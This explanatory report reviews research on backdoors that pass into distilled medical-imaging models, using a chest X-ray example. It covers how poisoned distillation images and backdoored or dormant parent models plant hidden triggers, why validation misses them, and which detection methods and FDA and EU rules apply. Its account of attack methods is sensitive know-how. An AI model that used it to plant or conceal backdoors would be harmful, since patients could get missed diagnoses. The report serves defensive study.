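Suppose a triggered film shows a collapsed lung, its false label is "clear", and the parent gives "clear" a probability of 5 percent. If the label and the parent count equally in training, the student's best output for "clear" is 52.5 percent, so it narrowly favors the false label. If the parent has nine tenths of the weight, that probability falls to 14.5 percent and the attack fails on that film. A real student cannot fit every film this exactly, but giving the parent more weight should still weaken the attack.

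*How to Backdoor Image Knowledge Distillation* (Ma, Wu and colleagues, 2025) found this pattern when it tested the classic attack on students with a clean parent. On CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small photographs in 10 categories, the attack success rate was close to 100 percent when the student learned only from labels and almost zero when it learned only from the parent. On CIFAR-100, the rate fell from above 80 percent to almost zero. A developer who distilled from a clean parent without labels therefore had some reason to think the student was safe.

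### Poisoned images that a clean parent misreads

This protection works only if the parent classifies the poisoned images correctly. A network with no backdoor can still misclassify an image altered to fool it, even when a person can barely see the change. Ma and colleagues poisoned the distillation data with images that carried the trigger and that the clean parent already misclassified as the attacker's chosen category. The label and the parent's output then match on the wrong answer, so both parts of the loss train the student to associate the trigger with that answer.

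In the X-ray example, suppose the parent gives an altered film of a collapsed lung a 90 percent probability of being clear. The table applies the formula above to this film and the unaltered one.

| Weight on the parent (λ) | Student's best output for "clear", unaltered film | Student's best output for "clear", altered film |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 52.5% | 95% |
| 0.9 | 14.5% | 91% |
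| 1 | 5% | 90% |

Ma and colleagues checked whether the students had learned the trigger itself by testing them on ordinary photographs with only the trigger added. On CIFAR-10, the parent was a ResNet-18, the student had about half as many parameters, and the attack was meant to make the student classify deer as frogs. Ma and colleagues tried 11 ways of altering the images. Six of them had attack success rates above 90 percent, whether the parent was given half the weight in the student's training or all of it. The two most effective reached 99 to 100 percent, compared with 3 to 4 percent for students distilled on clean data.

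The students with those two backdoors also scored 79 to 82 percent on clean photographs, slightly higher than the 74 to 77 percent for students without backdoors. Ma and colleagues don't explain why, but the images that the attack added to the distillation set may have helped. The least effective alteration gave success rates of only 13 and 6 percent. Ma and colleagues suggest that in such cases the student learned to recognize the alteration instead of the trigger, and the test photographs contained only the trigger.

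They repeated the attack on 10 ImageNet categories, trying to get Chihuahuas classified as Egyptian cats. This time they made the altered pictures with an image generator and included DeiT, a transformer, which is a different kind of network from a ResNet. Each cell shows the result for a student distilled on clean data, then for one distilled on poisoned data.

| Parent and student | Weight on the parent (λ) | Accuracy on clean images | Attack success rate |
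|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, smaller ResNet | 0.5 | 81% / 80% | 7% / 94% |
| ResNet-18, smaller ResNet | 1 | 77% / 51% | 9% / 90% |
| ResNet-18, DeiT-Tiny | 0.5 | 82% / 82% | 39% / 98% |
| ResNet-18, DeiT-Tiny | 1 | 67% / 66% | 19% / 92% |
| DeiT-Small, DeiT-Tiny | 0.5 | 83% / 83% | 29% / 98% |
| DeiT-Small, DeiT-Tiny | 1 | 71% / 70% | 22% / 94% |

The high success rates for the DeiT students overstate the poisoning's effect. DeiT students distilled on clean data already classified 19 to 39 percent of the triggered Chihuahuas as cats, perhaps because they often confused the two animals. Poisoning still raised that rate by 59 to 73 percentage points. The poisoned ResNet student that learned only from its parent would also have looked suspicious because it lost 26 percentage points of accuracy on clean images, although longer training improved accuracy in early trials.

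The rows where λ is 1 are the most relevant to a manufacturer that distills on unlabeled films. Labels had no influence in those runs, so the altered images and the clean parent's outputs were enough to plant the backdoor. These results suggest that distilling without labels does not prevent this kind of attack.

Making the student smaller did not stop the attack either. Ma and colleagues tested eight student sizes on CIFAR-10, from 11.2 million weights down to 3 million, and the attack success rate was 99 to 100 percent for all of them.

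The experiments used only one pair of categories per data set, and the paper gives conflicting accounts of which pair it used for CIFAR-100. By default, the attackers also made a poisoned version of every training image in the source category, which is far more than most real attackers could manage. In a separate test on CIFAR-10, Ma and colleagues varied the share of deer images they replaced. Replacing 10 percent of them (500 images, or 1 percent of the whole training set) gave an attack success rate of about 75 percent, and replacing all of them gave more than 95 percent. Accuracy stayed near 75 percent throughout. They did not test shares below 10 percent.

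The attackers in these experiments could also check how the parent responded to each altered image. A hospital employee who can add films to an archive probably can't do that with a manufacturer's unreleased parent model, but could if the parent were available for anyone to download. With an unreleased parent, the attack might still work if the employee used a similar model as a stand-in, but Ma and colleagues did not test this.

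### A parent that already has a backdoor

Many manufacturers will not train a parent model entirely from scratch. They may start from a public model or train on images whose origin they can't fully check, and either could give the parent a backdoor.

Distillation used to look like a remedy for this problem. A developer could train a parent on a large, untrusted collection of images, then distill it using a smaller, trusted one. Liu, Yi and colleagues (2023), in *INK*, tested this on four existing backdoors, using CIFAR-10 and a collection of German traffic signs. The backdoors worked on 79 to 99 percent of triggered images in the parents but only 0.1 to 3.5 percent in the students. None of the trusted images contained the trigger, so the parents' outputs on them were normal and did not expose the students to the backdoor behavior.

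The same study introduced a backdoor that survived distillation, with success rates of 85 to 100 percent in the students. Its trigger was a natural property of images, roughly how much the brightness varies across the image. Some images in any large collection, even a trusted one, contain the trigger. The parent gives the attacker's answer on those images, and the student learns to do the same. Pruning the backdoored network did not remove the backdoor either.

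A natural trigger should also set off the backdoor on some ordinary, unaltered images, which is a drawback for the attacker. A student could inherit an accidental fault in the same way. For example, a parent trained on unbalanced data might learn to associate high-contrast films with healthy patients. It would then pass that error on through any distillation set that contained such films.

In *BackWeak*, Wang and Zhao (2025) showed that a backdoor can survive even if the trigger never appears in the distillation data. They attribute this to the backdoor shifting the parent's outputs very slightly even on ordinary images, which the student learns to copy. The attacker only has to publish the parent, and does not need to know the student's design or have the developer's images.

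Researchers distilled a backdoored ResNet-34 into three small network designs by three methods on each of two datasets, CIFAR-10 and 50 categories from ImageNet, producing 18 students. The attack success rate was above 90 percent in 12 of the students, and the lowest was 61 percent. Accuracy on clean images stayed within 3 percentage points of students with clean parents. In a separate test, the backdoor also survived when the developer distilled on a different dataset from the attacker's, as a manufacturer would when distilling a public model on hospital films.

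Wang and Zhao also tested their trigger on networks that had no backdoor, and it fooled those networks on fewer than 6 percent of images. This control is important because some patterns can fool almost any network. On clean CIFAR-10 models, they found that the trigger from an earlier distillation attack succeeded 85 to 97 percent of the time. That attack's high success rate on CIFAR-10 students was therefore poor evidence that the students had inherited a backdoor.

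The backdoor did not always survive. The table shows results on CIFAR-10 with one student design.

| Condition | Success rate in the parent | Success rate in the student |
|---|---|---|
| Parent has half the weight, temperature of 5 | 99.9% | 97.4% |
| Parent has a tenth of the weight | 99.9% | 18.5% |
| Temperature of 1 | 99.9% | 21.1% |
| Backdoor trained in a way that kept it separate from the parent's ordinary behavior | 100% | 3.6% |
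| Parent repaired with clean images before distillation | 5.8% | 3.3% |

The fourth row shows that a backdoor can work perfectly in the parent but barely transfer to the student. A manufacturer therefore can't predict how much of a backdoor the student has inherited by measuring how strongly the parent responds to the trigger.

The student in the second row, which relied mostly on true labels, was nearly free of the backdoor and 90 percent accurate. Relying on labels protects against a bad parent if the labels are clean, but it leaves the student more exposed to someone who tampers with them. Putting more weight on the parent protects against false labels if the parent is clean. No single value of λ protects against both a bad parent and false labels, and neither weighting stopped the attack by Ma and colleagues.

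Temperature involves a similar trade-off. Mohammadshahi and Ioannou's students matched their parents' accuracy in more categories at a higher temperature, but in Wang and Zhao's experiments, raising the temperature from 1 to 3 increased the attack success rate from 21 to 96 percent. A developer who chooses settings that make the student match its parent more closely may also cause it to inherit a backdoor.

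Repairing the parent first worked well against this backdoor but lowered accuracy, from 88 to 71 percent in the parent and from 90 to 86 percent in the student. The repair also changes the parent's weights, so any clinical tests from before the repair would have been run on a different model.

### Backdoors that appear only in the student

Researchers have also described backdoors that stay inactive in the full model and become active after compression. According to Wang and Zhao, SCAR, a 2025 method by Chen and colleagues, creates a backdoor that is dormant in the parent and active in the distilled student.

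If such a backdoor works as described, testing the parent for it would find nothing wrong even with the correct trigger, so a clean result wouldn't show that the student is safe. Comparing the two models on ordinary films wouldn't help much either, because both behave normally on them.

Wang and Zhao dispute that SCAR plants a real backdoor. They argue that its trigger is a pattern that already fools clean networks, and that the attacker trains the parent to resist it but the student doesn't inherit that resistance. They tested a simplified version of SCAR. A strong trigger fooled the parent on about 1.5 percent of images and the students on 84 to 88 percent, but it also fooled a clean parent most of the time. A trigger that had almost no effect on clean networks fooled the students on only about 2 percent of images.

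The disagreement over the name makes little practical difference to a manufacturer, because in both accounts the student responds to a pattern that its parent ignores. Wang and Zhao's explanation also suggests a problem that can arise without an attacker in the supply chain. If a manufacturer trains a parent to withstand altered images and then distills it on ordinary ones, the student may not withstand altered images, so the parent's robustness tests may not apply to it.

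### Backdoors in medical imaging models

As of early December 2026, there seems to be no published test of whether a backdoor reaches a student through distillation on medical images. The medical studies put backdoors directly into the model they test, so they show that medical networks learn triggers easily, but not how often students acquire them.

*FIBA* (Feng, Ma and colleagues, 2021) compared four backdoor methods on the ISIC 2019 collection of skin images, with 10 percent of the training data poisoned. All four succeeded on more than 99 percent of triggered images. Accuracy on clean images was between 85.3 and 86.1 percent, compared with 86.2 percent for a model trained on clean data, a difference too small to raise suspicion. The team also attacked software that outlines kidney tumors on CT scans, trying to make it label the tumor as healthy kidney.

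An attacker may need to poison only a few dozen images. Tamang (2026), in *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection*, poisoned 1 percent of a chest X-ray training set, or about 47 images. The attack succeeded 98.9 percent of the time, compared with 2.9 percent for a model trained on clean data, and accuracy on clean images did not fall. Poisoning 10 percent was easier to notice, because average accuracy dropped from 87 to 76 percent and varied widely between runs. The images were only 28 pixels wide, much smaller than a real radiograph, so the result may not hold at full resolution.

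In the most recent study, *BAPLe++*, Khan, Nawaz and colleagues (2026) attacked medical foundation models, which are likely parents for future students. A developer can adapt some of these models without changing their weights by training a prompt, a small set of numbers fed in with the text description of each disease. The researchers planted backdoors in such prompts for four models, two tested on chest X-rays and two on tissue slides. Across 12 combinations of model and data set, the attack success rate was between 82 and 100 percent. In 11 of them, accuracy fell by no more than 3 points compared with a clean prompt, although some of the models were not very accurate to begin with.

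A backdoor made for MedCLIP, a chest X-ray model, kept nearly all its strength when its prompt and trigger were moved to another model, BioMedCLIP, but backdoors moved the other way became much weaker. Nobody trained a student, so this was not distillation, but it is relevant to a manufacturer that adapts a foundation model with someone else's prompt and then distills the result. The parent in that case is the model and the prompt together, so a backdoor in the prompt is a backdoor in the parent, even if the model's published weights are clean.

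*StealthMark* (2026) reports in its review of earlier work that other published attacks cover chest X-ray software that looks for several diseases at once, but that few researchers have studied attacks on software that outlines organs or tumors. *StealthMark* itself uses a backdoor harmlessly, to let the owner of a medical model prove that a copy is theirs. A manufacturer that licenses a parent model could therefore be distilling one with a deliberate backdoor, and may not know whether the student has inherited it.

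Together, the medical and distillation studies make it likely that an attacker could backdoor a medical student model, but it's harder to say how reliably. In Wang and Zhao's experiments with ordinary distillation, the attack's success rate was 93 to 99 percent on CIFAR-10 but 70 to 81 percent on ImageNet, which has larger images and, in the version they used, more categories. Chest X-ray datasets have large images but often only a few categories, so it's unclear which result an attack on them would resemble.

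### Whether it has happened to a real product

The attackers in all of these studies were researchers, and none of the studies reports a real attack on a medical imaging product. *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures* (Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues, 2026) describes eight ways someone might poison medical AI, which it calls "threat modeling projections, not documented incidents". In one, an insider with access to a hospital's image archive makes a pneumonia detector miss disease in a particular group of patients. In another, someone poisons a commercial foundation model that 50 to 200 institutions use.

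The absence of known cases is weak evidence that no attack has taken place. A backdoor causes no errors until someone uses the trigger, and the errors it then causes look like ordinary misses. Abtahi and colleagues estimate that a hospital would take 6 to 12 months to notice the attack on the pneumonia detector, and that the poisoned foundation model could go unnoticed for more than a year. These estimates are judgments, since there are no known cases to measure.

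They also conclude from earlier security research that 100 to 500 poisoned samples can be enough, however large the training set is. If that were true of distillation, an attacker would need to alter at most 0.25 percent of the 200,000 films in the invented manufacturer's distillation set. The experiments by Ma and colleagues can't confirm this, because they never tried fewer than 500 poisoned images and did not vary the size of the data set. Their results therefore don't show whether the number of poisoned images or their share of the data set matters more.

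An attacker who uses an artificial trigger also has to get it onto a patient's film before the software analyzes the film. A radiology technician who can alter films on their way into the archive may be able to do that. Someone who poisons a public data set from outside usually can't, and would need a trigger that already appears on some patients' films.

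## Whether validation would find a hidden trigger, and what else could

An attacker will normally choose a trigger that ordinary images lack, so a test on ordinary images is very unlikely to reveal the backdoor. Let r be the share of images with the trigger among those from which the manufacturer draws its test set. The chance that a test of n images includes at least one of them is

1 − (1 − r)^n

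If no patient's film has the white square from the chest X-ray example, r is zero, and a test set of patients' films will never include the square, whether the manufacturer uses 2,000 films or 2 million. Better labels and stricter pass marks don't help either, because the student behaves normally on every film in the test.

### Triggers that also occur by chance

A larger test can help if the trigger sometimes appears on ordinary films, as a hospital's own marker might. Suppose it appears on 1 film in 1,000. A test of 2,000 films would include two films with the trigger on average, but about 13.5 percent of the time (0.999^2,000) it would include none.

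Even two such films would barely change the result. The backdoor makes the student call a film clear, so it lowers sensitivity only on films that show a collapsed lung. If 200 of the 2,000 films show one, the chance that at least one of those 200 carries the trigger is 18 percent. If both triggered films showed a collapsed lung, missing them would lower measured sensitivity by 1 percentage point, which is less than the uncertainty of about 4 points either way from testing only 200 diseased films.

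In general, if the trigger is no more common on easy films than on hard ones,

fall in sensitivity = s · r · a

where s is the student's sensitivity without the trigger, r is now the share of diseased films that carry it, and a is how often it works. With s at 90 percent, r at 1 in 1,000 and a trigger that always works, sensitivity falls by 0.09 points. The trigger would have to be on 3.3 percent of diseased films to bring sensitivity down to 87 percent, the minimum in the illustrative change control plan. But a fall of 0.09 points still matters to patients. If hospitals ran the student on a million films a year and 5 percent showed a collapsed lung, it would miss 45 cases a year that it would otherwise have found.

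The manufacturer would need about 3,000 films with a collapsed lung, or about 60,000 consecutive films of all patients, to have a 95 percent chance of including at least one that has both a collapsed lung and the trigger. The student would miss about 300 of the 3,000 even without the trigger, so somebody would have to notice what was unusual about one more miss.

These figures assume that triggered films are scattered at random. If they all come from one hospital with an unusual marker, a test set may contain many of them if it includes that hospital and will contain none otherwise. In that case, adding hospitals would help more than adding films.

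### Adding possible triggers to test films

A tester can also add a suspicious pattern to a few films and see whether the student's answers change. In Wang and Zhao's experiments, the least successful backdoor worked on 61 percent of triggered images. If a tester added a trigger with that success rate to ten films the student had correctly flagged, the chance that no answer would change would be less than 1 in 10,000.

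The hard part is guessing the pattern. For their ImageNet experiments, Ma and colleagues used a white square 24 pixels wide on images 224 pixels wide. The square fits in 40,401 positions, so trying all of them on ten films takes about 400,000 runs, which is feasible. But if each pixel in the square could be any of 256 shades of gray, the number of possible patterns in a single position would have nearly 1,400 digits, so a tester can rule out a list of simple triggers but not every trigger.

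A changed answer doesn't prove there is a backdoor, either. The pattern might cover the collapsed lung, or it might also fool clean networks, as happened in some of the distillation experiments. The tester therefore needs a control, such as a similar network trained on data from a trusted source, to measure how often the pattern changes a clean model's answers.

### What a comparison with the parent adds

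A clean parent can serve as that control. The value of the comparison depends on which model has the backdoor, as the table shows for films of collapsed lungs. The table covers cases in which the trigger works and a clean model would detect the disease.

| Model with the backdoor | Films without the trigger | Films with the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Student only | Models usually agree | Models disagree, and the student is wrong |
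| Both | Models usually agree | Models agree, and both are wrong |
| Parent only | Models usually agree | Models disagree, and the parent is wrong |

If only the student has the backdoor, comparing its outputs with the parent's can reveal it, but only on films that carry the trigger. Suppose the manufacturer runs both models on a million archived films, of which 1,000 carry the trigger by chance. The student calls every triggered film clear, and the models disagree on 2 percent of the other films. At 5 percent prevalence, a clean parent with 90 percent sensitivity and 92 percent specificity would flag about 121 of the triggered films, 45 with a collapsed lung and 76 without, while the student would flag none.

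The overall disagreement rate would rise only from 2.00 to 2.01 percent, too little to notice. But on the triggered films the rate would be 12 percent, six times the usual rate, and in every one of those disagreements only the parent would have flagged the film. An engineer who sorted the disagreements by hospital, machine and visible markings might find the pattern. A parent-only check could therefore find an accidental trigger that a labeled test of 2,000 films would almost certainly miss. If the archive has no triggered films, though, the check adds nothing unless the tester guesses the trigger and puts it on some films.

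If both models have the backdoor, comparing them can be falsely reassuring even when the tester uses the right trigger. In one of Wang and Zhao's experiments, the trigger worked so often in both models that they must have given the same wrong answer on at least 97.3 percent of triggered images. A tester who looked only at agreement would conclude that the student was an excellent copy.

A tester could avoid this mistake by comparing the student's answers with and without the pattern, since a backdoored student changes its answer whether or not the parent does. The parent is useful for ruling out other explanations for the change, but only if the manufacturer has good reason to believe the parent is clean.

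If the parent has a backdoor that didn't reach the student, a tester who compares the two models and trusts the parent might reject a good student for disagreeing with it on triggered films. True labels for those films would show which model was wrong.

### Looking for a backdoor inside the model

A tester can have a program search for trigger patterns instead of guessing them one at a time. For each answer the model can give, the program adjusts a pattern step by step until adding it to images makes the model give that answer for most of them, while keeping the pattern as small as possible. If a much smaller pattern works for one answer than for the others, the model may have a backdoor. The tester needs the model's weights and some clean images, but not the poisoned data. Some methods then retrain the model to ignore the recovered trigger.

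This kind of search is better suited to a small, fixed trigger, such as a white square, than to a trigger spread across the whole image or a natural property like the brightness variation that Liu and colleagues used. The chest X-ray product gives only a few possible answers, so the tester has little basis for calling a pattern unusually small. The search can also find patterns that fool clean networks, so it needs a clean network as a control.

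A manufacturer could also inspect the signals inside the network. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Knowledge Distillation Based on Feature Variance Against Backdoored Teacher Model*, ran 100 randomly chosen images through normal networks and networks with three kinds of backdoor, and found that the internal signals varied more in the backdoored networks. To use this as a test, a manufacturer would need a clean network of the same design to compare against, and it may not have one if it downloaded the parent.

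Chen and colleagues used the finding to design RobustKD, a distillation method for a parent that may have a backdoor. It reduces the variation in the parent's internal signals, uses the true labels to preserve accuracy, and trains the student on the cleaned signals. Across four data sets and six network designs, they report that it reduced the attack success rate by an average of 85 percent. If that is a relative reduction, a backdoor that worked on 95 percent of triggered images would still work on about 14 percent, which is too many for a diagnostic device. They tested two kinds of backdoor and report that the method also worked against attacks adapted to it.

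RobustKD needs access to the parent's internal layers, so a company that sees only the outputs of another firm's model can't use it. It also targets backdoors that come from the parent, so there is little reason to expect it to stop the attack by Ma and colleagues, which works with a clean parent.

A manufacturer could instead repair the parent before distillation. Chen and colleagues object that existing methods of detecting and removing backdoors don't guarantee that the student will perform well. Wang and Zhao's results partly support this, because their repair nearly removed the backdoor but made the student less accurate.

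The manufacturer should inspect the finished student whatever it does to the parent, because this is the only stage at which a test can find a backdoor from any source, including one that was dormant in the parent or came from the distillation data.

### Checking the distillation images

A common way to clean a data set is to discard images whose labels differ from a trusted model's answers. This should work against the classic attack, but not against altered images that a clean parent misreads, because the parent's answer matches the false label. Ma and colleagues warn that filtering with the parent may not remove such images. The filter would also discard correctly labeled films that the parent got wrong, from which a student could learn to avoid those mistakes.

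Independent labels are more promising because the altered images still look to a person like what they originally showed. Suppose 10,000 of the 200,000 distillation films show collapsed lungs, and an attacker has altered 500 of those so that the parent calls them clear. If the manufacturer can get the original radiology reports from a system the attacker couldn't change, it can list every film where the report says "collapsed lung" and the parent says "clear". The list would include the 500 altered films and about 950 that the parent missed, so about a third of it would be poisoned, compared with 1 in 400 films in the whole set.

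If the attacker could also change the reports, radiologists would have to read the films again. A random sample of 1,000 would contain at least one altered film about 92 percent of the time, but usually only two or three. The radiologists would also find the parent's ordinary mistakes, so they would need to look for a feature the suspicious films shared, such as the same square in the corner. Nobody appears to have measured how well this works on poisoned medical images.

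Correcting the labels isn't enough, because the student also learns from the parent. Suppose the parent gives an altered film a 90 percent probability of being clear, and a radiologist corrects the film's label to "collapsed lung". By the formula in the previous section, the student's best output for "clear" is 45 percent if the label and the parent have equal weight, 81 percent if the parent has nine tenths of the weight, and 90 percent if the student learns only from the parent. The manufacturer therefore has to remove the film or stop using the parent's output for it.

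Ma and colleagues suggest three other checks, none of which they tested:

- Discard images if the parent's answer changes after a small alteration, such as a slight shift, or if the parent is not confident.
- Look for groups of similar images that the parent repeatedly assigns to an unrelated category.
- Screen the images for a repeated pattern that could be a trigger.

The first check would probably catch some altered images, because small changes can undo an alteration designed to fool a network. A confidence limit alone looks weaker, because Ma and colleagues attribute the success of their most effective attacks to the parent's high confidence in the wrong answer. They also note that stricter filtering can make the student worse. The parent is likely to be unsure about rare or subtle disease, so a confidence limit could remove the films the student most needs.

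### Data records, signed files and monitoring

Data provenance is a record of where each image came from and who has handled it since. If a hospital computes a digital fingerprint of each film when the scanner produces it, the manufacturer can later check whether anyone has altered the film. The record can't show that a film was genuine when the hospital made the fingerprint, and it gives little protection when strangers contribute images to a public collection. But it would let a manufacturer that finds one poisoned film trace the others from the same source and train a new student without them.

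Models need similar records. Chen and colleagues uploaded a backdoored network to Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models, then downloaded it from another account and distilled it. The student still responded to the trigger. Chen and colleagues point out that such sites can't guarantee systematic security checks.

A digital signature would not have helped in that case, because it shows only who signed a file and that nobody has changed it since. FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026), its current guidance on device security, makes the same distinction for data, stating that cryptographic authentication schemes "do not verify data validity". If the student learned a backdoor during distillation, the manufacturer would sign the model with the backdoor in it. Signing can still stop someone from replacing the student's weights after release, and it lets a hospital confirm that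 it is running the version the manufacturer tested.

Digital signatures can also make a trigger harder to use. FDA recommends that devices verify that incoming data has not been modified in transit or in storage. If the X-ray machine signed each film, the software could reject a film if someone later added a white square to it. This would not stop someone who placed a physical marker beside the patient before the exposure.

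Monitoring after release has an advantage over earlier testing because an attacker eventually has to use the trigger. But counting missed cases is unlikely to reveal it. Suppose a group of hospitals runs the student on 50,000 films a year, of which 2,500 show a collapsed lung. The student would miss about 250 of these, and chance alone would typically move that number up or down by about 15. If an attacker put the trigger on 20 films of collapsed lungs, the student would miss about 18 more. Abtahi and colleagues' estimate that a similar attack would take 6 to 12 months to notice may therefore be optimistic if the attacker chose only a few patients.

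Comparing the student with a clean parent would work much better at this stage. If the two models disagree on 2 percent of films, radiologists would have about 20 films a week to review. The parent would flag about 18 of the 20 triggered films, so radiologists would probably see the first one within days of the attack. They would also catch many of the student's ordinary mistakes. The hospitals would need a server that can run the parent and permission to send films to it. The method would fail if the parent had the same backdoor.

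### What regulators ask about poisoned data

In the December 2024 text of its guidance on change control plans, FDA asks what controls prevent and identify unauthorized access to the training, tuning and test data, or manipulation of them, such as "malicious addition or deletion of data." It also asks how the manufacturer will promote the authenticity of its data and trace problems to their source. FDA does not mention distillation, but images used only to distill a student are training data in its sense, since they help set the student's weights. It is less clear whether the questions cover data that another company used to train the parent.

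These questions are about controls on the data, not testing the finished model for a backdoor. The word "unauthorized" also excludes a person who contributes altered images to an open collection, since that person has permission to add them. The guidance is nonbinding and concerns only manufacturers that propose a plan. Its questions about monitoring would be useful here, especially one on how the manufacturer will track misdiagnoses that don't count as adverse events.

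FDA's cybersecurity guidance covers AI devices whether or not they have such a plan. It recommends that manufacturers analyze possible threats, including those from the supply chain, and test that their protections work. A careful manufacturer would include poisoned distillation data in that analysis and then need some evidence that its protections against such data work. But the security tests FDA lists are mainly for software, such as feeding it malformed inputs, scanning for known weaknesses and hiring people to try to break in. They do not include a search for triggers in a neural network. Software can pass all of them and still run a backdoored student, because the backdoor is in the weights and needs no flaw in the code.

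The guidance also explains how to comply with section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which is binding. Section 524B applies to submissions for devices that contain software, can connect to the internet and could be vulnerable to cyber threats. FDA considers a device with a USB port able to connect, so the workstation product would almost certainly qualify even if scans never left the hospital. The manufacturer must have processes that give reasonable assurance of cybersecurity, a plan for dealing with vulnerabilities after release, and a list of the device's software components.

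Section 524B does not specifically require a backdoor test or mention distillation data. The component list would probably not help, because neither the distillation images nor the parent is part of the finished product. The duty to issue updates is more relevant, because if someone discovered a backdoor that could cause serious harm, the manufacturer would probably have to fix it as soon as possible. The fix might be a new student, which would need its own validation and perhaps a new 510(k).

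FDA's January 2025 draft on AI-enabled devices is more specific about the threat. Hunton's *FDA Issues Draft Guidance on Managing Cybersecurity Risks Affecting AI-Enabled Devices* reports that the draft names data poisoning, described as deliberately adding inauthentic or maliciously modified data. This fits the altered images in the distillation attacks.

The most explicit legal requirement is in article 15 of the EU's AI Act, which will apply to medical devices from August 2028. Providers of high-risk systems must, where appropriate, have measures to prevent, detect and respond to attacks on training data and on pre-trained components used in training. The act defines training data as data used to fit a model's learnable parameters, which includes images used only for distillation, with or without labels. A downloaded parent is plausibly a pre-trained component, even though none of its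 weights end up in the student. Article 15 does not prescribe a specific backdoor test, but a notified body could reasonably ask how the manufacturer would detect poisoned distillation images, and the manufacturer could not answer with the parent's accuracy results.
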